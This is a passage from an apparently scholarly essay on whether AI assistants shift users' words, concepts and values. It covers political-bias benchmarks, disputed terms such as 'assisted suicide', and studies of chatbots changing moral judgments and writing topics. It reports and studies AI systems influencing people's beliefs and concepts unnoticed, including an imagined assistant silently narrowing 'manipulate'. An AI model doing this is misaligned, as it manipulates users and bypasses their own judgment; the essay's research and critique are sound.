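Anthropic's test, which it published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. One request might ask for an essay on why the Republicans have the better healthcare policy, and its twin for the same essay about the Democrats. Another model then checks whether the two replies are equally thorough, willing and well argued. Fortune (2025) reported these scores for models that newer ones have since replaced:

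| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

OpenAI had published a different test a month earlier, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. It worded each topic in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, to see whether the wording biased the model's answers. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, the test checks whether the model expresses political opinions as its own, amplifies the user's emotional language or covers only one side. The article objects that OpenAI never defines "bias". OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, but that figure depends on what OpenAI counted as a sign of bias.

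In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed about 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models and asked which way the answers leaned. On 18 of the 30 political questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans saw a slant. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

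All three designs can miss a bias in word choice. At the Boston abortion trial, "fetus" was the defence lawyer's word. An assistant that used it in essays both for and against abortion rights could do well on a paired test, because it might write both essays equally willingly, at equal length and with equally good arguments. Comparing the two can't reveal a slant that they share. A model that grades the essays may also miss the slant, because it learned its vocabulary from similar text. Members of the public will notice words that only their opponents use, but not words that everyone in the sample takes for granted.

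The narrow meaning of "manipulate" would be even harder to detect. Free trials set the interests of customers against those of companies, but liberals and conservatives both forget to cancel them, so someone designing a test that compares left with right would have no reason to include them.

Researchers could test the effect of word choice by replacing the disputed term in an answer with its rival, then asking people on each side whether the answer is still fair and whether its conclusion still follows. Fortune reports that Anthropic already gives Claude a related standard, instructing it to use neutral terminology and to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which requires describing a view so well that its supporters would accept the description as their own.

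### "Is that suicide?"

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Oregon tells an AI assistant that her mother, who is dying of cancer, plans to ask her doctor for drugs to end her life. The woman asks, "Is that suicide?" She and the assistant agree on every fact. Under Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, such a death is not legally suicide. The American Medical Association calls the practice "physician-assisted suicide" in its code of ethics, while supporters mostly call it "assisted dying".

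Word choice seems to affect what people will accept. In a 2013 Gallup poll about patients with incurable diseases, 70 percent of Americans said the law should let doctors end such a patient's life by painless means, but only 51 percent said it should let doctors help the patient "commit suicide". The questions also differed in who performs the final act, so the word "suicide" may not explain the whole gap, and the poll measured attitudes rather than concepts.

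Developers often run together four policies that would give this woman different answers.

The assistant tells her that it doesn't take sides on this. That keeps the developer's views out of her family's decision, but she learns nothing. The assistant also still has to choose a word for the process if she next asks how long it takes. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". That is fair about an assistant that changes the subject, but it seems too strong for one that keeps discussing the topic without giving a verdict.

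**Balanced presentation.** The assistant explains that some people call this suicide because her mother would knowingly cause her own death, and that others don't because the cancer is already killing her and she isn't choosing death over a life she could have. This may help the woman find out what she wanted to know. If she was worried about life insurance, under Oregon law such a death doesn't affect the policy. If she was worried about what her church would say, she can ask her priest. The assistant still has to decide which views to include and which to put first.

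**Following the user's terms.** The assistant writes "suicide" to her because she used that word, and "assisted dying" to her brother if he uses that term. This is courteous, and it works well when the word isn't the issue, as when the brother only wants help planning a last family holiday. It fails here because she is asking whether her word is the right one, and she and her brother could each think the assistant agreed with them. The policy also doesn't help the man who called an argument about the dishes "abuse".

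An assistant can try to stay neutral by using whichever word most people use. But it has to choose whose usage to count, and doctors, voters in Oregon and English speakers in general might not agree. Common usage is evidence of how others will understand a user who calls an assisted death "suicide" at a funeral, but not of whether people ought to use the word that way. An assistant that presents common usage as the answer treats a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how a word should be used, as a question about what the word currently means.

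Balanced presentation seems best for her question, but no policy is best for every question. For the user with the fitness app, majority usage would probably have been better than the narrow meaning. Following the user's terms is enough when no disputed word affects the answer.

### Is any wording neutral?

Critics reply that no wording is neutral, even in a balanced answer. The assistant might use "medical assistance in dying", the official term in Canada, but opponents there call it a euphemism. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* similarly called OpenAI naive or disingenuous for implying in an earlier Model Spec that it could separate "important context" from controversy. OpenAI's rule against "subjective terms" has the same problem, because people who disagree about assisted dying also disagree about which terms are subjective.

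The choice of which questions to treat as open isn't neutral either. OpenAI has its models call slavery wrong, as they should. But in 1850 slavery was a contested political question in the United States, and an assistant required to be balanced on such questions would have presented both sides. OpenAI concedes part of this in its March 2026 explanation, where it calls deciding what makes a model "helpful and safe" inherently value-laden.

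Defenders of neutrality can accept all of this and still argue that an assistant that tries to be neutral and sometimes fails is better than one that deliberately takes a side. "Assisted suicide" and "assisted dying" are both slanted, but less so than "killing the old" or "a beautiful release", and people on both sides can tell. Westwood and colleagues' results support this a little, since people of both parties noticed slant and a simple instruction reduced it. Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, that doesn't justify a developer in promoting its own concepts. The woman in Oregon would be worse off with an assistant that had stopped trying to be neutral, but she could also be misled by one that claimed to be perfectly neutral, so an assistant that chooses a term for convenience should admit that the term is disputed when she asks. Whether an assistant that takes no side can still shift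 what people value is a separate question.

### When neutrality gets in the way

The reply is less convincing against the objection that neutrality between existing concepts can block better ones. Ammann argues that legitimate changes in values are those people direct themselves, and that preventing such changes can wrong people. A society that stopped people from pursuing interests that might change their values would restrict their freedom to shape their own lives. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, she adds that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

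Ammann's account of how this happens draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes how values can "collapse" into explicit measures. When a school starts recording grade averages, its students turn their attention to whatever raises the average. Curiosity and wisdom don't appear in the figures, so people stop noticing when they are missing, which makes it harder to see that the measure was a poor one. Ammann thinks AI will strengthen this effect. Someone who reads job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong things. A system that ranks applications by the firm's stated criteria will pass over that candidate more reliably than a person would, and the firm may never learn that its criteria were wrong. She concludes that people should watch what explicit measures leave out, not that they should stop using them, since they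 make comparison possible.

Her argument is about values, but definitions can work the same way. An assistant that always applies a word's current meaning will overlook cases that might have shown what was wrong with it. The danger is greatest if a developer writes the definition down and trains the model to apply it. Ordinary usage is vaguer than a grade average and leaves more room for odd cases. It also changes, and models retrained on newer text will reflect those changes after a delay.

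Suppose Carmita Wood had consulted an AI assistant when she left Cornell, before anyone used the term "sexual harassment". An assistant with no opinion would have offered her sympathy at most. One that followed majority usage might have told her, as the officials did, that her reasons for leaving were personal. One that adopted her own terms would have helped little, because she lacked the term she needed. One that gave a balanced answer would have set out the views people already held, which did not yet include hers.

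OpenAI's 2025 rule for balance would not have solved this problem. Under that rule, each view received attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This works for factual claims, where evidence can justify giving a new idea attention. But evidence alone seldom settles how people should classify things they already know about, so the attention given to a new concept would depend mostly on acceptance, which it lacks by definition.

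Defenders of restraint can answer that an assistant may help someone develop a concept without promoting it. It could have asked Wood what the professor's behaviour had in common with things she already called wrong, whether other women had left for the same reason, and what "personal reasons" left out. It could then have suggested a few names for the pattern, given the likely objections to each, and left her to decide whether the pattern deserved a name. Some developers will be uncomfortable with an assistant that gives the same help to a man who thinks employers need a word for employees who complain too easily, but it would be promoting a concept if it helped only Wood.

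## Whether AI can change meanings across a society

Even if an assistant had helped Carmita Wood name what the professor did to her, she would still have faced the implementation problem of getting other people to use the name. A popular AI model can reach far more people than Wood's supporters could have, but that helps only if people can change meanings on purpose.

### Can anyone control what a word means?

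In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen argues that changes of meaning are largely beyond anyone's control. If semantic externalism is right, a word's meaning depends on influences outside any one speaker, and nobody understands those influences well enough to direct them.

Koslow (2022), in *Meaning change and changing meaning*, sets this theoretical dispute aside and looks at the history of languages. Some deliberate changes to English have lasted. "Disabled" has mostly replaced "handicapped", and "queer" has lost its negative connotations in many settings. Many others failed. Nineteenth-century reformers proposed dozens of gender-neutral pronouns, including "hiser" and "thon", and the newspaper publisher Horace Greeley reputedly offered a cash prize for one that people would use. Singular "they", which Shakespeare had used, finally spread instead.

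Koslow compares words to products competing in a market, and draws on linguistics to explain which ones catch on. Speakers avoid confusing ambiguity. When the words for "cat" and "rooster" merged into "gat" in twelfth-century Gascony, people soon began calling roosters by the words for pheasant, vicar and chick. Speakers also keep distinctions they need, so when Americans became embarrassed by "cock", they adopted "rooster". They avoid words that make a conversation awkward. This works against Haslanger's definition of "woman", since nobody wants to tell a girl at her birthday party that she will grow up to be subordinated. And they tend to replace obscure meanings with more obvious ones, as when people use "begging the question" to mean raising the question.

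Ambitious proposals often face several of these obstacles because they give a familiar word a new theoretical meaning. Small, convenient changes succeed more often. For example, "aunt" once meant only a father's sister, and "accident" once covered any chance event, good or bad.

How general a concept is also affects whether it can be redesigned. *The distinction between generic and specific concepts* (Van de Poel, 2025) argues that experts can design a concept such as "meaningful human control" for self-driving cars because it has a specific purpose in that setting. "Control" in general serves different purposes in engineering, ethics and politics, so no single purpose can guide its redesign, and many other concepts depend on it. Manipulation seems to be a general concept too, since people use it to talk about advertising, politics and family.

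### Changing usage through social norms

The philosopher Christian Nimtz is more optimistic. He relies on Cristina Bicchieri's theory that people follow a social norm because they think others follow it and expect them to follow it too. An engineer who wants to change a word's meaning therefore doesn't have to convince everybody that the new meaning is better. It may be enough to convince a group that others look to, and then to convince everyone else that this group has good reasons. If consumer lawyers started calling hidden cancel buttons manipulative, shoppers might follow them without thinking much about the definition.

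Nimtz objects that Koslow's generalisations describe language when nobody intervenes. Someone who knew only about addiction and the habits of smokers would have predicted that nobody could stop people smoking in pubs, but legal bans did. This is a fair point, though a norm about wording is much harder to enforce than a smoking ban. Nimtz also concedes that the method won't work for a word like "liberal", because political opponents don't look to the same people for guidance.

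Gibbons's *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention* describes several ways that attempts to change a word's meaning can also backfire. People may misunderstand the new meaning and pass on the misunderstanding. They may exploit it, as politicians do when they discredit accurate reports by calling them "disinformation", a useful word for deliberate falsehoods. Or they may stop trusting whoever proposed it. If someone says that a visiting speaker caused "trauma" on campus, others may take their later complaints less seriously. Gibbons thinks the riskiest strategy is to give an existing word a meaning that competes with its old one, which can backfire even when the intentions are good.

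An assistant that openly campaigned for a new meaning would face the same dangers in front of a larger audience. If it instead just used the word in the new sense in millions of ordinary answers, people would have much less to react against.

### How machine wording could become a norm

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes how AI could change meanings without anyone trying to, through a process it calls "recursive semantic normalization". People adopt wording that a model generated, other people encounter it, and this affects what everyone writes next. The result of each round becomes part of the conditions for the next. This can happen without anyone retraining a model on the new text.

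Suppose managers at a company use an AI assistant to write up staff complaints. An employee says her supervisor mocks her in every meeting. Managers used to call this "bullying", but the assistant tends to write "interpersonal conflict".

Generation happens when the assistant proposes that wording. Selection happens when managers judge it acceptable, perhaps because it sounds neutral. Uptake happens when they leave it in the report or start saying it themselves. Persistence happens when the wording stays in circulation, for example in old reports that managers copy from. To find out how much the assistant changed, we also need a no-AI baseline, which is how the managers would have written without it. If the company's lawyers had already been recommending "conflict", the assistant may have made little difference.

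Liapis and Panagopoulos derive five propositions from this model:

1. Generating text is not enough. If managers delete "conflict", or use it once and never again, usage stays as it was.
2. AI can preserve a usage as well as change it. If managers already wrote "conflict", the assistant may help to keep the word in place, and counting words won't reveal this.
3. Some people's uptake matters more than others'. A personnel director who prints "conflict" on the complaint form has more influence than a manager who writes it in an email. The people who build the model have a different sort of influence, because nobody can accept a suggestion that the model never makes.
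4. People who use the same model tend to change in the same direction. A thousand companies could drift towards "conflict" without consulting one another.
5. Small effects can add up if the model keeps favouring the same wording and people keep using it.

Liapis and Panagopoulos give three signs that a common wording has become a norm: people correct departures from it, they expect one another to use it, and institutions write it into their templates and rules. At the company, head office might send back a report that says "bullying", managers might come to find that word odd in a report, and the complaint form might have a box for "conflict" but none for "bullying". All this could happen without anyone knowing that the wording came from a machine.

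The form could also plausibly turn a change of wording into a change of concept. Staff who use it have to put a supervisor's campaign against one employee in the same category as a quarrel between equals. After a few years, they might draw the same conclusions about both, for example that each side should apologise.

### Two percent a month

The fifth proposition is easy to underestimate, so an invented calculation may help. Suppose 20 percent of the relevant reports now say "conflict", while the assistant, left to itself, would use the word in 80 percent. The gap between current usage and the usage the AI favours is 60 percentage points. Now suppose that 2 percent of the remaining gap closes each month. In the first month usage moves by 1.2 points, which nobody would notice. After *n* months, the share of the original gap that has closed is

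1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

After 36 months this comes to about 0.52, so about 52 percent of the gap has closed and "conflict" appears in about 51 percent of reports.

This result depends on several assumptions, most obviously the rate, which is made up. At 0.2 percent a month, only about 7 percent of the gap would close in three years. The calculation also assumes that the assistant's preference stays fixed, although the next version of the model might prefer "bullying".

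The calculation also assumes that nothing pulls usage back, but managers talk to their friends, read novels and hear from angry employees. If these influences undid 2 percent of the accumulated change each month, usage would cover only about 38 percent of the gap in three years and would never get past halfway. The calculation also attributes all of the change to the assistant, though the lawyers might have caused some of it.

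Even if every assumption held, the figure would describe wording. Every report could say "conflict" while managers went on disciplining bullies exactly as before.

### What researchers have measured

The best evidence that AI has changed language on a large scale comes from scientific writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They used earlier trends to estimate how often each word would have appeared without chatbots, then looked for words that appeared more often than estimated. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024.

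In an earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), Kobak and colleagues reported that "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. They also sorted the excess words by hand and found that almost all of them were about subject matter during the Covid pandemic, such as "respiratory", while almost all of those in 2024 were style words, such as "intricate" and "notably".

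Later figures are much higher. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) studied the full text of about 1.2 million open-access papers. The word "these" illustrates their method. It appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, when the earlier trend predicted 33 percent. So 67 percent of abstracts should have lacked the word, but only 50 percent did, a difference of 17 points. Even if models added "these" to every abstract they were used on, they must have been used on at least 17/67 of abstracts, or about 25 percent. If models used the word less consistently, the true share was higher.

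Holzwarth and colleagues combined many such words and estimated that 89 percent of papers showed signs of AI help by the end of 2025. Part of the increase over the earlier figure is due to their method, which puts the share for 2024 abstracts at 31 percent, compared with the earlier estimate of 13.5 percent. They also found that papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers used these words much less than other papers before 2023, but nearly as often by 2025, as the fourth proposition predicts.

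But a scientist can publish a paper containing "delve" without saying the word. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore studied speech, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They transcribed 737,083 hours of podcasts that a classifier labelled as unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT favoured, they built a no-AI baseline from words that ChatGPT did not favour but whose use had followed a similar trend before its release.

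In science and technology podcasts, people said "delve" about 44 percent more often than the baseline between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 rose in use and 8 fell, though only 15 of these changes were statistically clear. Sports podcasts showed no rise in "delve". By the latest months, science and technology podcasters were saying "delve" 15 percent less often than the baseline, while their use of "boast" and "meticulous" remained elevated.

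Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change which words people use, but not that the change lasts beyond the session.

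### What would show a changed concept

These studies show that people pick up words from machines, a necessary step for AI to change a shared language, but they don't show that anyone's concepts have changed. Someone who switches from "cup" to "mug" still treats the same objects the same way, and a podcaster who "delves" into a topic instead of exploring it draws no new inferences about it.

Word counts can also miss a change in meaning, because a concept can change while its word stays equally common. The Justice Department's 2002 memo on torture changed what counted as "torture" without requiring anyone to use the word more or less often. If assistants persuaded everyone that manipulation requires a lie, a count of the word "manipulate" might not change.

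Researchers can do better by looking at the words that appear around a word. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) does this with embeddings, which represent a word as a list of numbers based on its context. If "manipulate" used to occur near "pressured" and "hid", and later occurred mostly near "lied", its embedding would change. But *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) reports that critics challenged some proposed laws of semantic change as possible artefacts of this kind of measurement. Contexts can also change because the world does. If companies stopped hiding their cancel buttons, people would write less about hidden buttons, but their concept of manipulation could stay the same.

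Researchers could test this more directly by describing a lie, a hidden cancel button and a man who sulks until his sister lends him money, then asking people which are manipulation and whether the victim in each case has a grievance. They could randomly assign people to an assistant that uses the narrow meaning or one that uses the wide meaning, and repeat the questions months later without the assistant. To detect a change across a society, they would need to ask the same questions every year and compare heavy AI users with people who hardly use it.

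Comparing heavy and light users of AI may not show whether AI caused a change, because people who never use an assistant still talk to people who do. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, one highly connected speaker who stuck to a preferred word influenced even speakers who had no direct contact with it. Liapis and Panagopoulos say that a change appearing equally among heavy and light users counts against AI as the cause, but it might also mean that AI's effect had already spread to everyone. Knowing when each group changed would help to tell these possibilities apart.

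Researchers could also look for dated changes to the definitions in laws, school marking guides and complaint forms, and trace where the new wording came from. Liapis and Panagopoulos report no evidence yet of AI-driven conceptual change. Institutions may also let a model sort people directly. Wang (2026) argues, in the summary of a conference talk, that predictive models construct their own social concepts, which can then replace ours. If a bank lends according to a model's category of reliable borrowers, that category affects people's lives even if nobody has adopted a new definition of "reliable".

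### Who would be in control?

Scale solves the problem of reaching people, but not the rest of the implementation problem. If a company trained its model to use "woman" in Haslanger's sense, it would reach an enormous audience, but the conversation at the birthday party would be just as awkward as before.

Nobody seems to have chosen the changes that researchers have measured so far. For example, there is no sign that OpenAI wanted podcasters to say "delve". This fits Cappelen's pessimism fairly well, since a company can greatly influence language without controlling it.

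Still, a company can change how it trains a model. OpenAI's later models used "delve" less than human writers do, and podcasters' use of the word fell at around the same time. The fall also followed publicity about "delve" as a sign of AI writing, so it is hard to say how much of it the company caused. To control a concept deliberately, a company would have to keep the same meaning through several versions of its model, rivals' models would have to use the same meaning or have few users, and the public would have to go along. The evidence suggests only that scale has made it easy to spread wording that nobody chose, and that it gives those who train the models some power over which wording spreads. Nobody has shown that they can pick a concept and get a society to adopt it. If they could, people would lose much of the protection that Queloz and Bieber see in the difficulty of implementing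 conceptual change.

The narrow meaning of "manipulate" is a better candidate for such control than most. People could drop "delve" because they could hear it, but they can't hear a familiar word's meaning narrow slightly. Narrowing is also one of the small changes that Koslow finds can succeed. The main obstacle is that people would still want to complain about hidden buttons, and would probably find other words for them, perhaps "dark pattern", just as Americans found "rooster". But a rule that says "do not manipulate users" would not include the new words.

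## Whether people notice AI shifting their values

An assistant can narrow the meaning of "manipulate" most easily if its users don't notice. Researchers have begun to study whether people notice an AI's influence on them, but they have mostly measured people's judgments, values and writing topics, not which concepts they use.

### How far a short conversation moves people

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight actions were, from 1 to 9. One action was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked for five minutes to a chatbot built on ByteDance's model Doubao, then rated the action again. For four of the actions, the chatbot discussed the action and tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5.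 For the other four, it discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, although this result comes from only 26 people. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. About two weeks later, the averages were 4.7 and 6.8, respectively. Ratings barely changed after the neutral chats.

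The two-week figures need some caution because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one next time anyway. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked at the high ratings that participants gave before neutral chats. Those ratings held steady during the session but fell by the follow-up. The immediate effect therefore looks real, but part of the lasting one may be the usual shift towards milder ratings.

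A chatbot can also influence people when nobody has told it to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to move to another city for a better-paid job or stay in one that a partner likes. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations. The researchers had told each model to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or advocate any values.

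After each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard values questionnaire. Rahman and colleagues used it to score "personal focus", the weight someone gives to values such as achievement and independence minus the weight they give to values such as security, tradition and caring for others. Between the first and second dilemmas, this score rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more among people who talked to an AI than among people who read the list. That is an effect size (*d*) of 0.37 to 0.51, based on the starting scores' standard deviation of 0.84, which researchers usually call small to medium. Most of the change came from people giving more importance to achievement and status, and they didn't report caring much less about others.

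The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone considered without AI. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the list, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift.

The two experiments may differ in how long their effects lasted because Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight actions each time. A participant could remember what the chatbot had said about the manager. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma, for which the earlier conversation was less useful.

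In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), ordinary discussions with a language model barely changed people's opinions on a debate motion, but the model's stated position moved 1.2 points towards the other side on a five-point scale.

### What people noticed

Teng and colleagues say that their participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence, but they did not ask participants whether they had noticed it. They asked how likeable and convincing each chatbot was, and found no significant difference between the persuasive one and the neutral one, which talked about cats. This is weak evidence that participants were unaware, because someone can realise that a chatbot is trying to change their mind and still like it, or find it no more convincing than the neutral one.

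In the American experiment, people's ratings of the AI didn't predict how far their priorities shifted. This suggests a person's impression of an assistant is a poor guide to its effect on them, though a study of this size could miss a weak correlation. The conversations did influence the advice participants gave, which shared more words and ideas with the messages they had received than with the same model's messages to someone else about the same dilemma.

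Interviews provide better evidence about noticing, because the interviewer can ask people what they noticed. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about whether social media is good for society. Whenever they paused, an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side suggested how to continue. Each writer and an interviewer then watched a replay of the writing session together.

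Most writers felt fully in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One cited the suggestions they had rejected as evidence that they hadn't been influenced. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". But these writers had no control over which ideas the assistant suggested. A few noticed the slant. One was annoyed by it and argued back, but was still writing about topics the assistant had chosen.

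Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI. The odds that a writer would cover a topic were 3.97 times as high if they saw at least one suggestion about it. If 20 percent of writers would otherwise have mentioned addiction, that would raise the share to about 50 percent. In the text that people wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20 percent to about 29 percent. Part of this association may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. But people with the critical assistant also wrote more about addiction and bullying than people with no assistant, and that difference is harder to explain this way.

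The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now several generations old, and was more one-sided than most products would be. A current model might offer a wider range of ideas. It might also match a writer's style better, which would make its influence harder to notice, since some writers resisted because the suggestions didn't sound like them.

### People who ask for a verdict

Outside experiments, people often ask an AI to make judgments for them. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

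A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For value judgments, this means the user hands moral questions over to the AI. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion but keeps the final say. In a severe case, the user says something like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild potential appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. At a hundred million conversations a day, nearly 48,000 would have severe potential for distorted value judgments. The model Claude Opus 4.5 assigned these ratings. More than 95 percent of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a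 lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

In some of the severe cases, users asked Claude questions about their partners, such as "am I wrong" and "is this manipulation". Claude described the partners as "toxic" or "gaslighting", and the users seldom pushed back. Anthropic concludes that these users are "not being passively manipulated", because they ask for the verdicts. But they may get a concept along with the verdict, as the user with the fitness app did. Someone who hears Claude describe one unkind message after another as "gaslighting" could end up with a wider concept of gaslighting without asking for one.

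The researchers found no conversation in which someone's value judgments had demonstrably become distorted. They point out that this is not evidence that such distortion never happens. Their method could find a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation.

Users' approval doesn't fill this gap. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more positive ratings than average. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them also kept giving good ratings.

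### Why a changed judgment may not be a changed concept

If someone rates the manager's favouritism 8 before talking to the chatbot and 7 afterwards, the ratings alone don't show what changed. They may have a new belief about this case, such as that the manager was under pressure from his family. They may have a new priority, having decided that loyalty matters more than they thought. Or their concept of immorality may have changed, so that favouring relatives counts as less wrong wherever it happens. A changed concept should also affect how they rate actions that the chatbot never discussed. Teng and colleagues found almost no change in the average rating of the four actions paired with neutral chats, which is some evidence against a changed concept. But the chatbot argued for leniency about some actions and strictness about others, so any wider effects could have cancelled out in that average.

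The results on punishment raise a further doubt. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and after two weeks the chatbot had no clear overall effect on those ratings. People use concepts to draw inferences as well as to classify cases, so we might expect someone with a new concept of wrongdoing to draw different conclusions about punishment, though people may decide about punishment partly on other grounds.

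The other studies leave similar gaps.

| Study | What it measured | How the concept could have stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments of particular actions | People may have pictured the action differently |
| Rahman and colleagues | Priorities among values | Someone can value achievement more without changing what they count as achievement |
| *Beyond One-Way Influence* | Opinions on a motion | Someone can change sides for new reasons and keep the same concepts |
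| Bhat and colleagues | Topics and wording | A writer can bring up harassment with the same idea of harassment as before |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Signs that users had handed over their judgment | A user can accept a verdict on one partner and judge everyone else as before |

*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that public debate about AI and private conversations with it could unsettle several basic concepts at once, which might weaken the whole web of concepts that people rely on. The paper doesn't test this theory with an experiment.

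Psychologists and philosophers have measured concepts more directly, though not yet with an AI doing the persuading. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, asked 138 students to sort 240 descriptions of behaviour according to whether each was part of a mental illness. For about half of the students, the clear cases gradually fell from a third of the descriptions to about 4 percent. Those students became more likely to count ambiguous cases, such as a person who has few social contacts and tends to withdraw. The effect was small, but it occurred without anyone arguing for a wider concept, so an assistant might also shift a concept just by its choice of examples.

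Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, tried to change people's concepts by explaining why astronomers exclude Pluto from the planets or why palaeontologists count birds as dinosaurs. Some hours later, they invited the same people to a survey that looked unrelated. They used filler questions and a different account name to hide the connection, because people who can tell what a study is about often give the answers they think the researchers want. The explanations changed people's concept of a planet but not their concept of a dinosaur, so even a clear explanation backed by experts can fail.

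### An experiment on "manipulate"

Researchers could combine these methods to find out whether an assistant can change someone's concept of manipulation. Participants would begin by sorting short cases into manipulation and not manipulation. A few would be plain lies or honest requests, but most would be borderline, such as a friend who mentions an old favour just before asking for money. Each description would state the important facts, so that participants are less likely to imagine different ones. Participants would also say whether the person being influenced has a grievance, and which cases belong together, a question they can answer without using the word "manipulation".

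The researchers would then randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would discuss the fitness app with an assistant that openly argues for using "manipulate" only for lies. The second would discuss it with an assistant that uses this narrow meaning without stating it. The third would read about the app without any AI.

Two weeks later, everyone would take an apparently unrelated survey with new borderline cases. The mix of clear and borderline cases would stay the same, since changing it can shift people's answers by itself. The survey would use new cases because someone might remember what the assistant said about cancel buttons but never apply it to a friend asking for money. If people count fewer of the new cases as manipulation, see fewer grievances and group the cases differently, their concept has probably changed. If they stop saying "manipulation" but still think the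 victims deserve their money back, they have probably changed only how they use the word. The researchers could add the Harm Concept Breadth Scale, which measures how widely someone applies concepts such as bullying and trauma, to see whether the narrowing spreads to other concepts.

The researchers should also measure noticing directly. They could have half the assistants in each AI group use the wide meaning instead, then ask participants after the second survey which meaning their assistant had used. People who hadn't noticed would be right about half the time.

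Finally, the researchers would explain what each assistant had done, give the strongest argument for each meaning, and have everyone sort another set of cases. The group without AI would hear the same explanation, because learning about hidden influence might make anybody quicker to call things manipulative. The invented results below show the percentage of borderline cases that count as manipulation according to people whose assistant used the narrow meaning and people without AI.

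| Group | At the start | Two weeks later | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 60 | 62 |
| Open argument | 60 | 50 | 52 |
| Silent usage | 60 | 50 | 61 |

After two weeks, both assistants have narrowed the concept by 10 points compared with no AI, and a study that ended then would find no difference between them. After the explanation, the people who heard an open argument are still 10 points below the group without AI, so they seem to stand by the change. The people whose assistant used the narrower concept without saying so are only 1 point below, so most of them seem to have rejected the change once they knew how it came about.

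If the silent group didn't revert, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might think the narrow meaning is better or might have lost the habit of seeing hidden buttons as tricks. It would help to survey people again some weeks later and to ask them to answer the main objection to the meaning they chose. Those who judge a revision's legitimacy by reflective endorsement would count reversion heavily against the silent assistant. Those who judge it by the quality of the concept would reply that people might go back to a worse concept simply because they resent having been influenced.

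The experiment also has an ethical problem. Landes and Reuter chose concepts that experts had already adopted, because they thought it would be wrong to use their authority to spread concepts that don't serve participants' interests. Experts haven't agreed on what "manipulation" means, and the silent group would spend two weeks with a contested meaning that might stop someone from complaining about a real trick. Researchers could try a less important word first, such as "spicy", but people may give up its meaning much more easily than that of a word they rely on to make complaints.

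## Whether disclosure separates argument from manipulation

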